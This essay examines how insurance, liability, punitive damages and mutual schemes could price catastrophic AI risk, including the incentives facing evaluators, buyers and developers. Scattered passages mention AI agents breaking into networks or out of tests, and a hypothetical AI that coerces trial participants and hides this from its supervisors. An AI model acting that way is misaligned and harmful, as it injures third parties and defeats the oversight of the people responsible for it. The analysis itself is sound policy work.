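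The uncapped indemnities that Sellers reports from Anthropic's prospectus would give the developer a strong reason to prevent the losses they cover. In the pharmacy example, an uncapped indemnity would double what the repair is worth to A, from $150,000 a year to $300,000. The effect on safety depends on which losses the indemnities cover. If they cover only copyright claims, they add nothing to the incentive to prevent a cyberattack.

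Even an uncapped indemnity is worth no more than the developer can pay. If a developer with $10 billion in assets owed $15 billion to third parties after a disaster, they would recover about 67 cents on the dollar. If it had also promised customers $5 billion for their losses from the same disaster, and all claims ranked equally in bankruptcy, everyone would recover 50 cents on the dollar, and the indemnity would have shifted part of the customers' loss to the third parties.

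AI agents make it harder to know in advance who will pay for harm. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic has warned investors that it is unsure how far its contracts would protect it if its agents cause harm while acting for users.

### Who should pay the evaluator

Supporters of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers backed it because they paid when buildings burned down and so needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Today manufacturers pay for the tests, which gives UL a reason to be lenient. Weil argues that this still works because the people who buy a kettle are usually the people it might injure, so they want the test to be strict.

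Customer demand is probably only part of the reason manufacturers get safety marks for electrical products. American workplace rules and many building codes require approved electrical equipment, so a manufacturer would need a recognised mark even if shoppers ignored it. Weil's main point still holds, though, because a buyer who would pay for a safer kettle may not pay to protect a stranger from an AI model.

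For AI, Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests cars and publishes ratings. Nearly every American state makes car owners insure against harm to other people, and the insurers who pay those claims fund the institute. It rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, a feature that protects people outside the car. Trout's example of such a feature is headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers. Trout explains that insurers were able to organise the research because a few companies with most of the market can agree to share a cost, which hundreds of millions of drivers cannot do. Such cooperation between insurers is rare, though.

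The institute's record is also less encouraging for pedestrians than for people inside cars. Insurers founded it in 1959, but it did not publish ratings of pedestrian crash prevention until 2019. One possible reason is that many states require only about $25,000 of cover per injured person, so an insurer may pay a small fraction of what a death costs. An AI insurer with a low policy limit would have a similarly weak incentive to prevent harm to people other than its customers.

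A test that the developer pays for may be good enough for privacy and reliability, because customers will notice if certified products keep failing. For harm to strangers, Weil wants the developer's liability insurer to do the evaluation or hire the evaluator. The developer would still pay through its premium. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

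Paying evaluators from a common fund is another way to separate them from developers. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this approach with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors hired by the factories themselves. The factories they audited also cut their pollution. This is better evidence than the history of UL, because the researchers compared the two arrangements directly. A fund would also work for developers that can't buy much insurance. But AI evaluations would be harder to recheck than emissions readings, because no instrument measures the chance of an AI disaster.

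### What buyers did in 2025 and 2026

The available evidence suggests that buyers responded to some safety findings, mostly those about their own data. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it refused none of them. Australia and several other governments soon barred DeepSeek's products from official devices, mainly because they feared for their data. In March Amazon began offering R1 to its cloud customers as a fully managed service on its own servers, which removed much of the worry about data. Customers who wanted the model to refuse more requests had to add filters.

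Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of whether safety disclosures drive customers away. The company disclosed its models' break-ins and the gap in its bioweapon filters that quarter, and its revenue still grew by 45%. That was slower than before, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI, problems over data retention and possibly seasonal demand. Of these, only data retention resembles a safety concern, and it affects the customers themselves. This is one commentator's reading, and some buyers may have left over the break-ins without saying so.

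Cost was a more common complaint. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about the expense "the most fair criticism of AI so far". A company disappointed by its savings is unlikely to pay extra to protect third parties, though the survey doesn't show that buyers ignored safety.

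Some buyers are also preparing to switch suppliers if they need to. In *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, McEachran (2026) discusses the risk of relying on one supplier. A company that keeps a second model ready can react quickly to bad safety news, but it can react just as quickly to a lower price. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that caution could drive customers away and, as EconoTimes reports, that a severe incident could damage their trust.

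### Large customers and governments

Large customers might still demand protection for strangers because they fear scandal or lawsuits. Clothing companies did something like this after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, many of whom had been sewing clothes for Western brands. More than 200 brands signed a binding agreement to fund independent safety inspections at about 1,600 factories, whose workers were neither the brands' customers nor their employees.

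But they acted only after the disaster, and they had advantages that AI buyers lack. An inspector can find a cracked pillar or a locked fire exit, and a brand can move its orders to one of many other factories. A bank that wants a frontier model has only a few developers to choose from, and their reports are all vague about the worst risks.

A government has more reason than a bank to demand AI that is safe for people other than the buyer, because those people include its own citizens. But it may also want other things from a supplier. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The Pentagon had probably been negotiating with xAI for months, and less than a week later it still announced a contract worth up to $200 million.

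In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Information (2026) reported on August 27 that a judge had ordered the Pentagon to rescind the blacklisting because it was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the Trump administration. Anthropic won, but Nolan lists the Pentagon among the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus. A developer could reasonably conclude that the world's largest military buyer may punish a supplier for insisting on limits to how its products are used.

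The law could give private buyers a stronger motive to seek safety information. Some senators want users of advanced models, as well as makers, to face liability for misuse. This would extend the pressure that customers already feel over copyright to cyberattacks. If a pharmacy had to pay when its AI agent broke into another company's network, it would want to know how often the agent had done so in tests, and it would ask the developer for an indemnity.

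## Why the largest losses resist pricing

Only someone who expects to pay for the harm or suffer it will put a price on AI risk. That can work for a leak of patients' records. It works badly for a cyberattack that costs $50 billion, and not at all for human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay a claim or receive one. Leung and colleagues use six tests of whether a risk is insurable, and the worst AI risks fail at least three of them: the insurer must be able to estimate the chance and size of a loss, customers' losses must be independent, and the largest possible loss must have a limit.

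### Too few disasters to count

The statistical rule applied earlier to 10,000 faultless test payments also applies to years without an accident. If the yearly chance of an accident is p, the chance of n independent years passing without one is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n years without an accident, an insurer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n.

Suppose five developers have each gone four years without causing a $1 billion accident. That makes 20 developer-years, so the upper bound on a developer's chance of causing one is 15% a year (14% by the exact formula). The record doesn't rule out a developer that has such an accident every ten years. Showing that the annual chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 developer-years without an accident, or 600 years for the same five companies.

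Even this assumes that data from old years is as useful to an insurer as data from recent ones. Trout and colleagues warn that past claims will lose their value quickly because frontier AI changes fast. If evidence loses half its value each year, last year counts as half a year and the year before as a quarter. No developer can then accumulate more than two years' worth. Five developers would have at most ten, and the bound would stay near 30% however long the calm lasted. The calm may also be misleading, since the same report finds that agents' abilities are growing faster than their reliability. The worst incidents it lists have gone from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025.

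Disclosure can show whether a record of zero accidents is accurate, since a developer may have hidden an accident or failed to notice one. It can't lengthen that record, but it can add other evidence, of which near misses are probably the most useful kind. The American nuclear regulator has studied near misses since 1979, estimating how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core.

If models broke out of their tests ten times a year across the industry, and one breakout in 500 caused a $1 billion loss, the industry should expect such a loss about once every 50 years. Three years of honest reports, with 30 breakouts, would show that the true rate of breakouts was probably between 7 and 14 a year. But if all 30 were harmless, the reports would show only that fewer than about one in ten breakouts causes such a loss, so the 1 in 500 figure would still be a guess.

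Engineers estimate the chance of a disaster by breaking it into steps. If harm requires four safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in ten, all four should fail together one time in 10,000, provided the failures are unrelated. But if one attempt in 100 comes from a model that can fool all four, the chance of all four failing is about one in 100. If a developer disclosed how its safeguards worked, outsiders could look for such shared weaknesses, although they could never be sure they had found them all.

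Insurers already estimate the cost of events that have never happened. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, total losses came to more than $240 billion. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same exercise for AI.

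These scenario exercises estimate how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, and insurers need both to set a premium. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters might be global or set off further disasters, which would make even the cost harder to estimate. They still expect the exercises to be useful, partly because people who work through a disaster in detail think of ways to prevent it.

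That leaves the probability to expert judgment. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) put it at 0.38%. The groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuading others, but their estimates hardly moved. Sharing information doesn't always make estimates converge, at least when no one can check them against events.

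### Losses with no typical size

The worst earthquake on record may have cost hundreds of times as much as a typical one, whereas nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Statisticians call such losses fat-tailed and often describe them with a Pareto distribution. If every loss is at least $100 million, the chance that one exceeds x is ($100 million ÷ x)^a, where a is the tail index. A lower index makes very large losses more likely. If a is greater than 1, the average loss is $100 million × a/(a − 1).

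| Tail index | Median loss | Average loss | Average payment under a policy with a $2 billion limit | Chance that a loss exceeds $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $159 million | $300 million | $255 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | $188 million | $1.1 billion | $359 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | $200 million | Infinite | $400 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If losses have an infinite average, the average of past losses never settles, because a new record eventually pulls it up again. Real losses have a ceiling. If it were $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the average at an index of 1 would be about $1.5 billion, and each tenfold rise in the ceiling would add another $230 million.

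An insurer can price the policy with the $2 billion limit without knowing the index very well. If the chance of a loss is 1% a year, the insurer should expect to pay $2.6 million a year at an index of 1.5 and $3.6 million at 1.1, and an ordinary loading for error would cover the difference. But the total expected harm is $3 million a year at 1.5 and $11 million at 1.1. The policy covers 85% of that harm at 1.5 and only a third at 1.1, so anyone who used the premium to measure the total expected harm could miss most of it.

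Loss records would take a long time to settle the question. After 30 losses of more than $100 million each, an analyst whose best estimate of the tail index was 1.5 could say with 95% confidence only that it lay between about 1 and 2. The average loss is finite only if the index is above 1, so 30 such losses would barely be enough to tell whether the average is finite.

Carolyn Kousky and Roger Cooke conclude in *Explaining the Failure to Insure Catastrophic Risks* (2012) that this can raise the price an insurer needs to stay solvent above what customers are willing to pay. In the example above, an insurer would need about $740 million of capital to cover 19 out of 20 losses in full at an index of 1.5, and $1.5 billion at 1.1. If that capital backed nothing else and cost 8% a year, the customer would pay $59 million or $122 million a year for it, against expected claims of $2 million to $3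 million.

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows that a lack of data can by itself be a reason to give extreme events more weight in a forecast. Someone who has seen only a few outcomes doesn't know how widely outcomes vary, and has to allow for the possibility that they vary far more than the sample suggests. Weitzman combined this with the assumption that money becomes ever more valuable as people approach ruin, and found that society should pay an unlimited amount for protection. He concluded that the answer depends on how an analyst treats the very worst cases, about which there is almost no evidence, and he didn't recommend unlimited spending.

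William Nordhaus replied that the infinity comes from assuming that misery has no limit as consumption approaches zero. That seems right, and setting a limit makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on which limit someone chooses. AI developers have far less history to draw on than climate scientists, so Weitzman's point about small samples should apply more strongly to them.

Facts about how far a failure could spread may be more useful here than facts about how often failures occur. If a developer could prove that no agent can reach more than 1,000 customer accounts before an independent system shuts it down, an insurer could put a ceiling on the loss and stop worrying about the index. Such a ceiling is plausible for a payments agent but much harder to imagine for a stolen model or an engineered virus, both of which can keep spreading after the developer has lost control.

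### When every customer uses the same model

Pooling works because customers usually have their bad years at different times. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, so the expected claim is $10,000 per customer. An insurer wants enough money to pay every claim in 999 years out of 1,000. The table shows how much it needs per customer if the losses are independent, and if a fifth of the risk comes from the failure of a shared model, which happens once in 500 years and affects every customer.

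| Number of customers | All losses independent | One-fifth of the risk from a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | $1 million |
| 1 million | $10,300 | $1 million |

When losses are independent, an insurer with more customers can hold less money per customer, until it needs little more than the expected claims. With the shared model, it needs the full $1 million per customer however many customers it has, because they all claim in the bad year and each new customer adds to the total loss. If money set aside for these policies costs 8% a year, each customer would have to pay about $80,000 for it, eight times the expected claim.

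Sharing capital with hurricane policies, as described earlier, would help if there were 10,000 customers and a $10 billion loss. With a million customers, the loss would be $1 trillion, which is more than the combined capital of all the world's reinsurers in 2025 (somewhat more than $700 billion).

Even a very weak correlation between customers' losses causes problems in a large pool, an effect Kousky and Cooke call micro-correlation. If any two customers' losses have a correlation of 0.01, an analyst comparing a few customers would probably see no connection. But the total losses of two separate groups of 1,000 such customers have a correlation of about 0.91. Two reinsurers that each took one group would have their bad years together, although each might think it had taken on a different risk.

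The links between AI users are unlikely to be weak. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. They also warn that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown, and that insurers could worsen the slowdown by suddenly withdrawing cover.

An insurer that knew which models its customers used could cap its total exposure and charge more to customers that have no backup model. Its prices would then reflect the risk better, but many customers would still depend on the same models.

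### No one left to pay or collect

More data could at least narrow the estimates for a disaster that people survive, but market prices would leave out the risk of extinction even if everyone knew its probability.

An insurer that covered a developer's liability for human extinction would never pay a claim, so competition should push the price of that cover to zero. If a developer could somehow prove that its model had a 5% chance each year of killing everyone and no chance of doing any lesser harm, a rational insurer would cover it for the administrative cost alone. Courts couldn't award damages after an extinction either, so even full disclosure of the risk would add nothing to the developer's premiums or expected damages.

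Share prices would also do little to penalise a developer for adding to the risk of extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that extinction sets the return on every share and bond to −100%. An investor worried about extinction would therefore gain nothing by selling the developer's shares and buying a bakery's, since both would become worthless. Both companies might find it more expensive to raise money, but the developer would face no additional increase for having caused the danger.

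### What interest rates could reveal

Extinction risk should still affect the real interest rate, which is what savers earn after inflation. Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Rates also rise if people expect AI to make them rich, because they expect to have plenty of money later. On this view, fear of extinction can raise interest rates today even if nobody could collect a payout afterward.

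A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, puts numbers on the argument:

real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ σ

Here σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another, and extinction risk works like extra impatience. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1% and σ equal to 1, the rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would, without faster growth, raise the rate from 2% to about 3%.

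The evidence for the growth half of the argument is fairly good. Using surveys and bond yields from many countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, long-term real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point. For the half about death, they rely mostly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people plan around their own deaths, but not that bond traders think about the risk of everyone dying.

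When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument online in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He still reads this as evidence that markets don't expect AI to cause explosive growth soon, but admits that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates.

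A moderate risk of extinction would be even harder to detect. A 10% chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, so it should raise the 30-year rate by about a third of a percentage point. Halperin says long-term rates have risen by about ten times as much since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks have been fighting inflation. Bond prices could easily already reflect a risk that most people would consider appalling, without anyone being able to detect it.

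Other objections concern what people expect and how they respond to it:

- A high rate can't show whether investors expect riches or extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds another reason for high rates, which is that households may compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives.
- Uncertainty can push the rate down, because people who fear a poor future save more. A disaster that leaves survivors therefore has the opposite effect to extinction.
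- Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not one thing. If AI brings new products worth saving for, people may not save less. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, but say that extinction risk would raise rates even then.
- A trader who bets on extinction profits only if other traders come to share that fear before it happens. Few people may bother to correct a price that ignores it.

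Recent studies have made the signal look less reliable. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading developers released major models. Interest rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Rates should have risen if news of faster progress had made investors expect either riches or extinction.

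Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that estimate would have fallen by almost three points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also test whether extinction fears explain the whole movement by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same date. Both become worthless if humanity dies out, so a change in that risk alone shouldn't affect their relative price. The relative price did change, so extinction fears can't be the whole explanation.

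The falls in interest rates have many possible explanations. AI may enrich people who save most of what they earn, which would lower rates. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* gives another explanation, and Andrews and Farboodi describe a related theory in which faster growth makes the government's debt safer, though they found little sign of this in the price of insurance against an American default. They also cite Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which finds that rates rise around the release of models that anyone can download, a pattern that no theory of extinction risk obviously predicts.

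Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI news explains why the long-run real rate in the United States has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in the rate over the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained perhaps a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained. Investors may learn about AI gradually between releases, which this method would miss, but neither study supports reading the higher rates of 2026 as a sign of growing fear of AI.

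Even if interest rates reflected the danger from AI perfectly, they would do little to make developers careful. Everyone faces the same rate, so a hospital that borrows to build a ward would pay for the danger just as a frontier developer would, and a developer that halved its own risk would get no discount.

### Whether a rough price is better than none

People who favour insurance or liability for AI mostly accept that its risks can't be priced precisely. But they argue that a crude charge would be an improvement, because developers currently pay almost nothing for the catastrophic risk they impose on others. Trout's earlier argument that even a crude premium can discourage excessive activity is one version of this reply.

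Whether a rough price is better than none depends on how far it is from the true expected harm. In the simplest model where each further step towards safety costs steadily more than the one before, a charge of half the true expected harm achieves three-quarters of the benefit of the right charge. A charge of twice the expected harm achieves no net benefit, because the loss from excessive precautions cancels the gain from sensible ones. A charge of three times the expected harm leaves the public worse off than no charge.

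Errors of that size are possible, given how far experts disagree. But a charge equal to the average possible harm, weighted by likelihood, is better on average than no charge, however uncertain everyone is. This is a good argument for charging a best guess, but a weaker one for an insurer's premium, which includes an extra margin for uncertainty. That margin needn't distort the developer's choices if it stays the same whether or not the developer is careful. The discount for a safeguard does affect those choices, so the insurer has to get it roughly right.

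Insurers will price a disaster with almost no past losses, as the nuclear insurers mentioned earlier do, but only up to a limit. Trout thinks the limit may not matter much, because developers' safety efforts probably change little once possible damages pass a certain level. That seems right for precautions that prevent losses of every size. For example, a team that stops models from escaping prevents both $2 billion and $2 trillion losses. The argument is less convincing for precautions that matter only in the worst cases, such as delaying a model that might be able to deceive everyone testing it. An insurer with a $2 billion limit has little reason to pay for a delay that mostly prevents losses far above that limit.

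Trout also replies that a government agency would struggle with the same ignorance, since nearly all the expertise is inside the AI companies. This is a fair criticism of anyone who rejects insurance but trusts a regulator to know better. A regulator that orders a $20 million safeguard has implicitly judged that it prevents more than $20 million of harm.

But a regulator needs less precision. It can require the safer of two designs without knowing how dangerous either one is, and it doesn't go bankrupt if it underestimates a loss. It can also count harm that no market would charge for. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, and concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under fairly conservative assumptions about how much people value the future.

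A simpler calculation uses the roughly $13 million that American agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. By that standard, eliminating a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 340 million Americans is worth about $4.4 billion a year, and eliminating a 1-in-10,000 chance is worth about $440 billion. Neither figure includes people in other countries or future generations. Because the figures differ a hundredfold, a government that wanted to charge for the risk would still need a better estimate of its probability than developers now publish.

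## Ways to cover losses beyond the reach of private insurance

Insurers might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, but a disaster could cost thousands of times as much. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to charge developers for the rest, or at least to ensure that someone can pay the victims. These aims can conflict, because a government promise to compensate everyone after a disaster makes victims safer from ruin but gives the developer less reason to prevent the disaster. A charge for the risk of human extinction could make a developer more careful, even though nobody would be left to compensate if extinction happened.

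### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore proposes that courts charge for the danger earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it, by adding punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. The same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident. If a court awarded $1 billion after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million, because 99 times out of 100 it would pay nothing. For the developer to expect to pay $1 billion, the award has to be $100 billion:

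punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of the smaller accident

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical clinical trial in which an AI system tricks or coerces people into testing a risky drug and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, and awards each participant an extra $20 million, or $2 billion in total. The example does not divide this total by the chance that the trial would harm participants in this way. The developer would therefore expect to pay the full $2 billion only if that harm was certain to happen. If its chance was one in ten, the awards should total $20 billion.

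Few developers could pay a punitive award of $100 billion, which is more than the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share offering. Alphabet or Microsoft could probably pay it. A developer with $20 billion in assets would go bankrupt, so if the accident had a 1% chance of happening, its expected payment would be $200 million instead of the $1 billion it should be. Weil's proposal is meant to reach developers who couldn't pay for the largest disasters, but it falls short if the smaller accident is so unlikely that the award for it also exceeds their assets. Insurance may not help, because some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages.

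A court would also have to divide the award among the victims. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

share = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected uninsurable harm. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause. E<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the larger danger. E<sub>P</sub> is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the danger, and 0.2 if they cut the danger by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

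The result depends heavily on what C<sub>T</sub> means. Suppose the smaller accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would do $500 million of harm. If C<sub>T</sub> is the expected harm, it is $5 million, and the formula gives the correct total of $100 billion. But Weil also describes C<sub>T</sub> as the harm that the system has actually done, which would be $500 million and would reduce the total award to $1 billion. A law based on the formula would have to define C<sub>T</sub>.

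N is the hardest number for a court to estimate. Weil suggests that expert testers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate how likely the model is to be capable of each one and how likely it would be to carry it out. The total would be a minimum, since the testers could miss some. The jury would have to judge the danger by what a reasonable developer could have known when it trained or released the model, without being swayed by the accident. A published rating such as "very low" would be little help, because in the earlier example it could justify an award of either $1 billion or $100 billion. Weil responds to these difficulties by arguing that a regulator would have to make a similar estimate earlier, with less evidence.

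Current American law would mostly prevent such awards. Courts usually require proof of malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award in Weil's clinical trial would be 200 times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

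Punitive damages could also encourage the wrong precautions. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could reliably find smaller accidents linked to the larger danger, and expects their estimates to vary so much that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan warns that liability in general can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. Punitive damages would make that problem worse, because a single internal estimate of catastrophic risk could be worth billions of dollars to a plaintiff.

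A developer might prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the larger danger, for instance by keeping a deceptive model away from medical trials. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants the formula to weight E<sub>P</sub> heavily. This would direct more of the money to the most relevant cases, but the formula still can't charge a developer that has no smaller accidents.

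### An insurance mandate and a shared insurer

Trout would rather require developers to buy insurance before anything goes wrong. The proposed law would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and cover only certain catastrophic risks. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and cover from a captive (an insurer the developer itself owns) would not count. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, or widespread failures among AI agents.

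A looser law would be easier to obey but less useful. Trout expects that if many AI companies had to buy policies of about $100 million for all sorts of harm, several insurers would compete to sell them. The insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed and wait to learn from small claims what to charge.

The stricter law has the opposite problem, because it requires $2 billion of cover and Trout thinks insurers would sell only about $500 million. If no developer could operate without the full amount, frontier development would stop, which Trout does not want.

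Trout proposes using the threat of a more expensive alternative to get developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the state would make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, which pools their money to sell cover that none of them would sell alone. The mutual should be cheaper because it would return any surplus to the developers.

Suppose five developers each need $2 billion of cover and each has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. They put $400 million each into a mutual, enough to pay one claim. If that money costs them 8% a year, each pays $32 million a year for capital and $20 million for expected claims, a total of $52 million before expenses. An ordinary insurer would charge $120 million to $200 million, based on Trout's estimate of 6 to 10% of the limit, if it sold the policy at all. But the mutual would have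 only half the money it needed if one new method of attack worked on two developers' models in the same year.

The other members of this mutual would bear four-fifths of the cost of any accident, so they would have good reason to watch a careless one. Nuclear operators own a mutual that requires its members to join an industry institute, which inspects their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts that when one operator did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the operator's board and to the government regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

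Frontier AI developers may find mutual insurance harder than American electricity companies did. The electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by showing each other their plants. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and each would have to open its systems to an insurer that the other partly owned. The mutual could hire independent inspectors and bind them to secrecy, but it would still need confidential access to far more than developers publish.

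Trout also points out a danger in having only one insurer. Courts in negligence cases often judge a company against its competitors, so the insurer could reduce its claims by keeping standards low across the whole industry, and might avoid funding research that would raise them. Strict liability would remove this incentive.

### The nuclear model and its cap

A $2 billion policy would cover only 4% of a $50 billion accident. In the US, the Price-Anderson Act makes more money available for nuclear accidents. As Trout and colleagues describe it, private insurers provide about $500 million and the nuclear industry about $13 billion, with the government as a backstop. The industry pays its share only after an accident, when the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute. With about a hundred reactors, that comes to roughly $130 million per reactor.

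The Act caps the operators' liability at what the insurers and the industry provide. It commits Congress to seek a way to compensate the remaining victims but doesn't set aside the money, so the government's part is uncertain.

European countries have a smaller version. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. The paper also warns that an AI version could cause disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". It is much easier to agree that a reactor has released radiation than that an AI model caused a bank to fail.

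In the 2024 paper on catastrophic losses, Trout proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers would have to carry insurance for these events and would be strictly liable for them, up to a cap. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue a hospital or cloud company that used the model. Those companies would not need insurance for the same accident, and insurers could put more of their money behind the developer's policy.

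Whether a liability cap is a subsidy depends on how much the developer could otherwise pay. Suppose an accident does $50 billion of harm, and an AI scheme provides $500 million from insurers and $20 billion from the industry, with liability capped at the total. If the developer has $10 billion in assets, victims recover $20.5 billion instead of $10 billion, so they gain from the scheme despite the cap. If the developer has $900 billion, it could have paid for all the harm, and the cap shifts $29.5 billion of the loss to victims, or to taxpayers if the government covers it. If such an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, that subsidy is worth $29.5 million a year on average.

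Trout recognises the problem and says the cap should be well above what the liable companies could pay. Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and suspects it would only make them do less. A $200 billion cap would have cost victims little in 2024, because no stand-alone AI developer was worth that much. Anthropic's offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, so the same cap could now be a large subsidy, although the company's shares would fetch far less after a disaster.

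Even the nuclear subsidy is hard to measure. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. Estimates depend heavily on assumptions about accidents larger than any the country has had. Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government modest net revenue. But a government that charges for a guarantee makes money until a large enough accident happens, so the revenue doesn't show that the charge was adequate.

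Weil opposes this model for AI because nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, whereas regulators know how to make a reactor safe even if its operator's liability is capped. Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the most extreme losses instead. This is a strong argument against capping liability, but not against the industry's contribution, which adds money that a bankrupt developer couldn't provide.

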